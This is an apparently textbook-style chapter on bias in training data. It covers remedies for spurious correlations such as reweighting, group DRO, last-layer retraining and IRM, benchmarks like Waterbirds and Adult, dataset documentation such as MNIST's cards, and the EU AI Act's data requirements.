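Benchmarks can also steer research on bias. By 2021 more than 300 fairness papers had used the Adult dataset, the 1994 census extract with a $50,000 income cutoff. According to *Retiring Adult*, by Ding, Hardt and colleagues, researchers first chose it partly because it recorded sex and race, and it later became a standard example in fairness software. Its documentation did not explain exactly where the data came from, so Ding and colleagues had to match its columns against more than 400 variables in old census surveys to find out.

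The $50,000 threshold is unusually high. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was above the incomes of 76% of people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. This makes it seem that men and women can be given equal acceptance rates with little loss of accuracy. A model that always predicts "below" accepts no men and no women, so its acceptance rates are equal, and it is right about 76% of the time. The standard model is right 85% of the time, so equalizing acceptance rates never has to reduce accuracy by more than about nine points. If the threshold were the median, the model that always predicts "below" would be right only half the time.

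Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with the actual incomes and varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. They tested three common methods for equalizing acceptance rates. The methods reduced accuracy substantially more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The conflict between definitions of fairness also changed with the threshold. Researchers using only the original dataset could not have found this, because it records only which side of $50,000 each person's income was on.

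To replace the Adult dataset, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from newer census data covering every state and several years. Differences between groups, and the effects of methods meant to reduce them, varied greatly from state to state. One task keeps Adult's $50,000 income threshold so that researchers can substitute it for Adult, though they can also choose other thresholds. In the 2018 version of this task, always giving the more common answer is right only 63.1% of the time, so the same fairness method may appear to reduce accuracy more there than on Adult.

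## Correcting the data or the training

A developer who has found a misleading cue can change the data, how the network is trained, or both. Adding a warning to the prompt does not change the learned rule, and it improved image-and-language models by only a few points. The best remedy depends on whether the developer knows what the cue is, which examples contain it, or only that the examples came from different places.

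In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, the dataset researchers most often use to compare these remedies. They placed photographed birds on backgrounds of water or land, and a model has to tell water birds from land birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, with 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water. The rest are 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. Each combination of label and background is a group, and worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

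### Collecting the missing cases

If more data is available, the developer can search it for images of water birds on land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) measured how much this could help in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They made versions of Waterbirds with different shares of exceptions and used average-loss training on each. The table gives worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

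| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% with the usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% with the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% with the usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Balancing the backgrounds added 18 points without changing the training method, much as crossed sevens had helped Kodak's digit reader. Removing the backgrounds from the training images added almost nothing. A network that has seen birds only on grey has probably never had to separate a bird from the trees behind it. Grey digits worked better in Colored MNIST because the test digits were grey too.

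A developer who can cut out the birds would therefore do better to paste them onto many different backgrounds. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes such random alterations as a way to remove a feature, since a network can't use a cue that varies independently of the label. New photographs are more realistic but can be expensive. If one water bird in 20 is on land, finding 1,000 water birds on land by chance takes about 20,000 photographs of water birds.

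### Weighting the examples

If no more data is available but someone has recorded the background of every image, the developer can give the exceptions more weight. Suppose a training set has 100 water birds, 90 on water and 10 on land, and 100 land birds in the opposite proportions. An image with a land background then shows a land bird 90% of the time. Weighted training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w_g = \frac{n}{m\,n_g},$$

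where $g_i$ is the group of image $i$, $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $m$ is the number of groups. Here $n = 200$ and $m = 4$, so each common image has a weight of $200/(4 \times 90) = 0.56$ and each exception a weight of $200/(4 \times 10) = 5$. Among the images with a land background, the 10 water birds now have a total weight of 50, the same as the 90 land birds, and the background no longer predicts the label. Showing the network each exception nine times as often has the same effect on average.

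Repetition adds no new birds. If three of the ten water birds on land happen to stand beside a fence, fences will appear in 30% of that group however often the images repeat. A wrong label on one of the ten counts as much as nine wrong labels elsewhere. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample gives an idea of the loss. For the 100 water birds it is

$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{90 \times 0.56^2 + 10 \times 5^2} \approx 36.$$

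If losses vary equally within both groups, the weighted average loss is about as uncertain as an average over 36 equally weighted birds.

The developer could instead discard images from the larger groups until all the groups are the same size. In the example this leaves 40 of the 200 images, and on Waterbirds it leaves at most 224 of 4,795. Kirichenko and colleagues cite results in which a network trained on such a subset still had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. So few images can be enough probably because networks for Waterbirds usually start from weights already trained on ImageNet.

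### Training for the worst group

Weights based on group size ignore that some groups are harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues instead choose the network parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest loss on whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \text{loss}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps a weight for each group. At each training step, it raises the weight of groups with a high loss, then adjusts the network using the new weights.

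With standard settings, the method often made little difference. Networks trained either way classified nearly every training image correctly, including the 56 water birds on land, yet average-loss training scored only 60.0% on its worst group in the test. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with few blond men, both methods scored 41.1% on their worst group at telling blond hair from dark. Once a network has memorised every example, the loss is near zero for all groups, so weighting the groups or minimising the largest group loss can't change much.

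Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder, either by stopping training early or by making the usual penalty on large network weights up to 10,000 times as strong. On Waterbirds, average-loss training with the strong penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image lowers its average loss most by fitting the common ones. Worst-group training with the same penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%.

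They then added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. This compensates for small groups doing worse on new images than in training. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 water birds on land as for the 3,498 land birds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy after a wider search for good settings. MultiNLI is the set of sentence pairs in which negation suggests a contradiction.

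| Dataset | Misleading cue | Average-loss training | Weighting by group size | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Gender | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Negation | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, simple weighting achieved most of the gain of worst-group training, and the remaining gap is only about two standard errors. On MultiNLI, weighting did slightly worse than no correction. Sagawa and colleagues think this is because it overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others.

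Worst-group training lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5% for a mix of images in which 5% were exceptions (birds on unusual backgrounds). If both kinds of exception have the worst-group accuracy, accuracy on usual backgrounds would have fallen from 98.8% to 93.6%. The corrected model would then make fewer errors overall if more than about 16% of the images were exceptions. Below that share, a developer would choose it only if mistakes on the exceptions do more harm or fall unfairly on some people.

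### Retraining the last layer

The networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on the usual backgrounds recognised birds well when the background was plain grey. Even the one whose training data contained no exceptions was right at least 94% of the time in each group. Its features contained enough information about the birds, but its last layer, which combines those features into an answer, gave the backgrounds too much weight.

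Their remedy keeps the rest of the network and replaces only that layer. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features the network computes from image $x$. The developer fits new weights $W$ and $b$ on a small set $B$ that has equally many examples from each group:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \text{loss}(W\phi(x)+b,\; y) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1.$$

The last term is a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the new layer can drop unnecessary features. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the layer on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Retraining one layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with more than a million images.

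The comparison with other methods is slightly uneven because the balanced images came from the validation set, the labelled data reserved for choosing settings. The new layer therefore learned from exceptions that most other methods used only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labels should train on them. They also found that reusing the original training images worked less well.

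Retraining the last layer fails if the network never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues tried it on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above each car or truck. If the digit contradicted the vehicle in 1% or 5% of the training images, the new last layer could recognise the vehicles almost as well as a network trained without digits, but it could not if the digit always agreed with the vehicle.

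An ImageNet classifier's reliance on texture is harder to correct by retraining only the last layer. On images whose shape suggests one object and whose texture suggests another, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can help the group on which the classifier performs worst but remains susceptible to misleading cues.

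A corrected network can also lose its correction when somebody reuses it. Developers often take an existing network and fit a new last layer to their own data, which may contain the old bias. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) simulated this on CelebA in *BiasFlow*. A network with worst-group training scored 86.3% on its worst group, but only 40.7% after they fitted a new last layer to the biased data. A network with average-loss training scored 40.0% in the same test, so almost none of the correction remained.

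To make the correction last, they added a penalty to the training of the whole network,

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\lVert \mu_{c,1} - \mu_{c,0} \rVert^2}{d},$$

where $C$ is now the number of classes, $d$ is the number of features, and $\mu_{c,1}$ and $\mu_{c,0}$ are the average features of men and women with hair colour $c$. The penalty pulls these averages together. With it, the refitted network scored 64.1% on its worst group. This is a real improvement, although a separate classifier could still read a person's sex from the features 72.2% of the time, down from 92.5%.

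### Comparing several sources

When nobody has recorded the cue but the developer knows which hospital, scanner or group of writers each example came from, the developer can try invariant risk minimisation (IRM). This method searches for one rule that is the best available for every source.

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one part of the training set and 90% in the other. The best log-odds for a rule based on colour are therefore $\pm\ln(0.8/0.2) = \pm 1.39$ in the first part and $\pm\ln(0.9/0.1) = \pm 2.20$ in the second, so no single colour rule is best in both. Shape is equally reliable in both parts, so the best log-odds for a rule based on shape are $\pm 1.10$ in each.

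Finding such a rule exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left( R_e[\Phi] + \lambda \left| \frac{d}{dw} R_e[w\Phi] \right|^2_{w=1} \right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's score for an image, $R_e$ is the average loss on source $e$, and $w$ multiplies every score. If making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss on a source, the derivative is not zero and training adds a penalty weighted by $\lambda$. The network trained with this method correctly classified 70.8% of the training images and 66.9% of the test images, compared with 17.1% of the test images for average-loss training.

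The penalty checks only one number per source, which is not enough in an example by Kamath and colleagues. Shape matches 90% of the labels in both sources, while colour matches 80% in one and 75% in the other. The labels are 1 and −1, the loss is half the squared error, and each rule's output has the sign that the shape suggests. The table gives the size of the output and the loss on a new source where colour matches only 10% of the labels.

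| Rule | Output when shape and colour agree | Output when they conflict | Loss on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule using shape alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Average-loss training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

All three rules follow the shape and so give the right label 90% of the time, but colour affects the IRM rule's confidence the most. In both training sources, the IRM rule is overconfident when the cues agree and underconfident when they conflict. Multiplying every output by the same number reduces one error but increases the other, and these effects cancel, so the penalty is zero. Adding more sources doesn't help if colour matches more than 72% of the labels in each.

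These calculations assume unlimited data and perfect training. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on this case, IRM and average-loss training did about equally well. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2020) also found IRM no better than average-loss training on a different set of coloured digits.

### Finding the exceptions

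A network's early mistakes may reveal the exceptions even if nobody knows the cue. Networks tend to learn simple cues first, so one that has just begun training on Waterbirds classifies mostly by background and gets the exceptions wrong. Just Train Twice, an early method, trains one network and then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first misclassified. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, but it needed group labels on the validation set to choose its settings.

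Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove for an idealised network when early losses separate the groups. Let $\alpha$ be the share of examples that follow the misleading cue, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of that cue and of the intended one. If

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

then early in training the expected loss is below $\ln 2$, the loss of a fifty-fifty guess, for examples that follow the cue and above it for exceptions. With 95% of examples following the cue, it has to be just over 1.1 times as strong as the intended one. With 70%, it has to be 2.5 times as strong.

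Their method first trains a network to rely on the cue as much as possible. After each pass through the data, an example with loss $\ell$ is weighted by $\exp(-\ell/\text{median loss})$. An example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with ten times that loss has a weight near zero. A second network is then trained with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its own scores. This network has little left to learn from examples that the first already classifies well, so it relies more on other features.

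The method averages each example's loss over the training of each network. An example with a high average in the first network is probably an exception. Fazla and Hashemi keep these examples, fill the rest of the quota with others chosen by how difficult they are for the second network, and train an ordinary network on the selected examples. On Waterbirds they kept 10% of the images, about 480, which is enough to fit all 240 exceptions and an equal number of usual images.

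The next table compares worst-group accuracy after training on all the data, with each class weighted equally, and after training on three different 10% subsets. The "Hardest 10%" subset is based on a standard difficulty score that doesn't separate the two kinds of cue.

| Dataset | All the data | Fazla and Hashemi's 10% | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 62.2% |
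| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 35.2% | 66.0% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% | 28.5% | 51.1% |

These are good results for a method that uses no group labels, although the gain on MetaShift is only two or three times the variation between runs. Training on the hardest examples worked well for Waterbirds, but for MetaShift and UrbanCars-B it worked less well than training on a random selection, so success on Waterbirds alone is weak evidence that a method will work on other datasets. As with the other remedies, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell, from 98.0% to 92.8%.

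Wrong labels are a problem for all methods of this kind. When a network classifies by background, a land bird on land mislabelled "water bird" looks like an exception. Suppose 5% of the images are exceptions and 3% of all labels are wrong, about the average that Northcutt and colleagues found in test sets. Then 4.85% of the images are correctly labelled exceptions and 2.85% are usual images with wrong labels, so about 37% of the apparent exceptions are labelling mistakes. Giving them extra weight would teach the network to repeat them. A developer can avoid much of this by checking the selected images before training on them.

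### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

Many reported gains shrink when the ordinary method is set up as carefully as the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared average-loss training with eight special methods, including IRM and worst-group training, on seven datasets with several sources each. The sources included photographs, cartoons and coloured digits. They left out one source at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out, which took 45,900 networks in all. No special method beat average-loss training by more than one percentage point on average. With average-loss training, they also beat the best earlier results they cite on four of the datasets, probably because they used larger networks, more random alterations of the images and more careful tuning.

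The baseline has also risen on Waterbirds. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues', and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's, which balanced the classes. The best scores with correction stayed between 91% and 93%. Correction still adds more than ten points, but a developer who compares a new method with the oldest baseline would credit it with nearly thirty.

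Most of the Waterbirds methods use labels that mark which images are exceptions, at least in the validation set, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave their methods only the source of each image. That probably explains much of the difference in results, because correction works best when someone has already identified what needs correcting.

Choosing the settings requires the same knowledge. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among 20 combinations of settings in three ways and got these average results on the three sources of Colored MNIST.

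| Settings chosen for accuracy on | Average-loss training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the hidden source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only in the last row, where the model was chosen using data that a developer would not have. This is because, on new images from the usual two training sources, a network that reads only colour scores higher than one that reads only shape, so a developer who picks the higher score will pick the colour reader. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also attributes poor choices of model to misleading cues in the validation data. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original IRM experiment used test accuracy to select its settings, so its 66.9% is probably too high.

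Galstyan and colleagues had the same difficulty with a method of their own. On digits whose colours they had swapped between classes, it scored 34.3% when they chose the model using the training colours and 95.9% when they chose it using new colours. They found no reliable way to choose the model without the new colours.

According to Kirichenko and colleagues, virtually all methods in this field use group labels to choose their settings, even those that don't train on the labels. Developers also need enough labeled examples to compare models. With only 56 validation images in the smallest group, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of four percentage points, so a developer could not tell whether a model that scores 91% on that group is better than one that scores 88%.

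### Corrected models in new hospitals

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a correction made with one hospital's data still works elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models to detect three conditions, or the absence of any finding, in chest X-rays from Boston. They used average-loss training and five methods for removing shortcuts or improving generalisation. To measure fairness, they compared how often the models made the mistakes most likely to delay treatment, such as missing a disease, in different groups.

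The corrections worked on new X-rays from Boston. Models trained to minimise average loss had miss rates for an enlarged heart that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some corrected models closed this gap while ranking patients about as well overall. However, among models trained to recognise X-rays with no finding, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies.

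Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate on the new data too, but fairness carried over less consistently. The researchers compared the fairness gaps in Boston with those elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and patient attribute. In five of these, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relation was positive but weak. For fluid around the lungs, the gaps between age groups in Boston and elsewhere were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). For a collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps between white men and Black women was −0.50.

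A fairness gap can appear at a new site because the change of site affects one group more than another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Stanford, where it wrongly called ill men and ill women healthy at nearly the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Weighting the Stanford images by sex would not have helped, because there was almost no gap at Stanford to remove.

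The models that stayed fairest in new places were often those whose features revealed the least about patients' age, sex and race. A developer can measure this before sending a model to another hospital by training a simple classifier to predict these attributes from the features, as Deng and colleagues did for the celebrity photographs. This helps developers choose between models, but a low score doesn't guarantee equal error rates at the next hospital, which still has to measure them.

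### When each remedy applies

| What the developer has | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A way to get the missing cases | Collect or create them | New images bring cues of their own |
| Group labels for the training data | Weighting or worst-group training | The network memorises the few exceptions |
| A trained network and a small balanced set | Retrain the last layer | The network lacks the right features |
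| Several known sources in which the cue varies | Invariant risk minimisation | No gain over ordinary training |
| Only the examples and their labels | Find exceptions from early mistakes | Wrong labels look like exceptions |

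## Deciding whether a dataset is fit for a use

Most developers train and test their models on datasets that somebody else built. These developers did not see who declined to take part or which data a program removed, so they depend on the documentation and whatever they can check themselves.

### Datasheets and how people fill them in

Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating conditions, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the same for datasets. Its questions cover motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The composition questions include whether the data is a sample of a larger set, whether it represents that set, and how anyone verified this. Others cover who collected the data and what they earned, whether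 the raw data still exists, and which groups of people the dataset identifies.

Datasheet questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues advise dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans, and oppose writing datasheets automatically because makers would then skip this reflection. They also warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Makers can only write down what they know. MNIST's makers could have described the people who wrote the digits in more detail, but not the rounding error that left the digits half a pixel off centre, because they had not noticed it.

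Dataset documentation is often missing. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card, the site's own form of documentation, with any text in it, but these datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

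Even the popular cards had little about limitations. The section on considerations for use, which covers social impact, biases and known weaknesses, made up 2.1% of their text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) assessed how complete each section was in a sample of 321 cards. About 68% of the descriptions were at least partly filled in, compared with 17% of the sections on how the dataset was made and 9% of those on considerations for use. 18% of the cards explained who had produced the source data. Practice may have improved since 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that organisations register no training dataset without a datasheet.

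### Two records of MNIST

Suppose a German postal company is considering MNIST for a program that reads handwritten postal codes. German codes consist of five digits, so the dataset at least has the right labels. It could not cover Dutch codes, which end in two letters. The company finds two public records, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MNIST* and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* (1998). The last column of the table shows what the company would learn from NIST's conference report and the 2019 reconstruction.

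| Question | Hugging Face card | UCI record | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the digits? | Half Census Bureau employees, half high school students | No answer | Only 48 people wrote the Census half of the test set |
| In which country? | No answer | No answer, but lists the US NIST as a funder | United States |
| When? | No answer | No answer, but gives 1998 as the dataset's date | By early 1992 |
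| How did the makers prepare the images? | Scaled to 20 by 20 pixels, centred by centre of mass | Link to another website | Nobody has the exact program |
| Where did the labels come from? | Writers labelled their digits after drawing them | No answer | NIST told the writers which digits to write |
| What are the known biases and limitations? | Headings with no content | No such heading | Isolated digits, filtered by a program that lost many touching ones |

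The Hugging Face card is much better than the other one. A reader who recognises the Census Bureau can work out which country the digits came from, and the card describes the scaling and centring well enough for someone to prepare new images in roughly the same way. But the sections on biases and limitations, where a German user would most need help, contain only a note that more information is needed. Someone other than MNIST's three creators added the dataset to the site, where people downloaded it about 98,000 times in one month.

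The card also lists 7,000 images for every digit, 6,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, but a quick count of the labels in the files gives different numbers.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,923 | 6,742 | 5,958 | 6,131 | 5,842 | 5,421 | 5,918 | 6,265 | 5,851 | 5,949 |
| Test | 980 | 1,135 | 1,032 | 1,010 | 982 | 892 | 958 | 1,028 | 974 | 1,009 |
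| Total | 6,903 | 7,877 | 6,990 | 7,141 | 6,824 | 6,313 | 6,876 | 7,293 | 6,825 | 6,958 |

The dataset card gives 7,000 images for each digit, but no digit has exactly that many, and there are 25% more ones than fives. The error does little harm by itself. If a mark looked equally like a one and a seven, the training frequencies would raise the probability of a one from 50% to about 52%. But whoever wrote the card probably divided 70,000 by ten instead of counting, so the card's other statements are worth checking too.

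### Tests before using MNIST in Germany

The company first has to decide how many errors it can accept. Suppose it will tolerate misreading 2% of codes. If errors on the five digits are independent, this allows an error rate of about 0.4% per digit. The best methods misread only 0.13% of MNIST's test digits, so they easily meet this limit on MNIST.

German handwriting could push the error rate above this allowance. Many Germans write a one with a long upstroke, which makes it look like an American seven, and cross their sevens to tell the two apart. Neither record gives how many of these ones or crossed sevens MNIST contains. If a tenth of the digits in postal codes are ones and the program misreads 5% of them, those mistakes alone add 0.5 percentage points to the error rate per digit, which is more than the allowance. The company therefore needs to test the program on local handwriting.

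| Test | Result that would count against MNIST |
|---|---|
| Read the codes on 2,000 real envelopes, each from a different sender | More than 50 misread codes |
| Read a one and a seven from each of 1,000 local writers | More than about 2% misread |
| Train the same network on local digits and read the same envelopes | Far fewer errors than with MNIST |
| Show the program letters, stains and foreign postal codes | Many confident readings |

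If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 2,000 envelopes would contain 40 misread codes on average. More than 50 would be good evidence that the rate is higher, which would rule out MNIST as the only training data. Fewer than 30 would be good evidence that the rate is lower. If the count is between 30 and 50, the company needs to test more envelopes.

The second and third tests help explain a failure. If ones and sevens each make up a tenth of the digits, a 2% error rate on both would use up the entire 0.4% allowance. The company could then add German ones and sevens to the training set, as Kodak did with crossed sevens. If a network trained on local digits makes just as many errors, the envelopes are hard to read or the program cuts the digits out badly, and replacing MNIST would not help. Any training set of only digits could fail the last test, so the remedy is a separate check for inputs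 that are not digits.

The company can reject MNIST as a test set for the finished program without running an experiment. A test set has to resemble the German envelopes the model will read, because the company has no other way of knowing whether the model reads them well. Training data can come from anywhere, as long as the resulting model reads those envelopes well.

### What EU law requires

The company may have no legal duty to run any of these tests. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for training data, applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, last updated October 2026), a system can be classed as high-risk either because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education or recruitment.

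Sorting letters is not on that list, but marking exams may be. The entry for education, reproduced by Limante (2026) in *AI in Education*, covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes". A program that reads the numbers pupils write and marks their answers seems to fit. One that only copies the numbers into a spreadsheet for a teacher might qualify for an exception for narrow procedural tasks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines that human involvement does not by itself take a system off the list. Before relying on the exception, the provider must document its reasons. The provider is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

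The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the EU AI Act's rules on data as amended in July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce them. This applies especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, for example when crime predictions determine where police look for crime. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measures, which should reveal the use of a proxy label such as medical cost.

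The EU AI Act requires the data used for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary omits the quoted qualifications, which makes the rule look stricter than it is. The data must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. MNIST alone would be hard to defend for marking German exams, but a combination of datasets can meet the standard, so MNIST with enough German digits added might pass.

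Article 10 doesn't give a number for "sufficiently". Official technical standards should eventually make this more concrete, and a provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. As of October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development. Until they appear, a provider has to choose and justify its own limits, as the postal company did with its 2%.

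The EU postponed these duties partly because the standards were delayed. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made them law from 27 July 2026. Article 10 will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

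### When developers may use sensitive data

To find out whether a model makes more mistakes for one group than another, a developer has to know who belongs to each group. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health. Age and sex are not among them, so comparing errors for men and women needs no special permission. However, checking whether a model that reads handwritten exams often misreads the writing of pupils whose hands shake because of an illness requires health data.

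The amended AI Act allows developers to use such data for detecting and correcting bias, under a new Article 4a. (It replaces Article 10(5), which older guides still cite.) The use must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, with strong security and measures such as replacing names with codes.
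- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one, Article 4a, also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of all other AI systems and models, but it does not require these added groups to look for bias. It has applied since the amendment took effect, so providers can prepare before their Article 10 duties begin.

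EU bodies disagreed about how strict the conditions should be. The Commission proposed requiring "appropriate safeguards", according to IPEX's summary. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the permission narrow and limited to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Parliament also proposed stricter conditions.

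### Measuring errors without collecting too much

The case for collecting sensitive data is that leaving it out does not make a model fair. The health-cost algorithm did not use race as an input but was still biased, and Obermeyer and colleagues could show this only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. The new regulation's preamble similarly calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest.

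A list of pupils with neurological illnesses can leak, and a school or an employer could use it to discriminate. People who gave the information to a doctor for treatment may not want a software company to have it. These harms can occur even if the developer finds no bias.

The safeguards against such harms also make measurement harder. A developer that has deleted its data cannot repeat the test after retraining the model or selling it to schools in another region. Repeating the test matters because fairness in one place often does not carry over to another, as the chest X-ray models trained in Boston showed. And if no one else may see the data, independent auditors will probably have to collect their own.

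One way out is to use a less sensitive stand-in, which the first condition encourages, but a poor stand-in can hide the problem. Suppose the exam reader misreads 6% of digits by pupils with a motor disability, who make up 5% of the total, and 2% of digits by the rest. The developer does not know who has a disability, so it flags pupils at schools with a specialist support unit. These schools teach 80% of the pupils with a disability and 10% of the others. If the school itself has no effect on errors, the gap the developer measures is

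$$4 \times \big(P(\text{disability} \mid \text{flagged}) - P(\text{disability} \mid \text{not flagged})\big) = 4 \times (0.30 - 0.01) \approx 1.1$$

percentage points instead of 4, because most of the flagged pupils have no disability. Synthetic handwriting can mislead as well, as the tests on Ge'ez numerals showed.

A better compromise is often to collect sensitive data from a small group of paid volunteers who agree to this use, and to keep it out of everyone else's records. The National Physical Laboratory needed only 401 volunteers to find large differences in the police face search. Volunteers may not write like pupils under exam pressure, and small groups give imprecise results, but a large gap would still show.

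Correcting a model with worst-group training requires a group label for every training example, which could mean a health record for every pupil whose writing is in the training set. Retraining only the last layer requires group labels just for a small balanced set, so a developer that has to protect its pupils' data has good reason to try it first.
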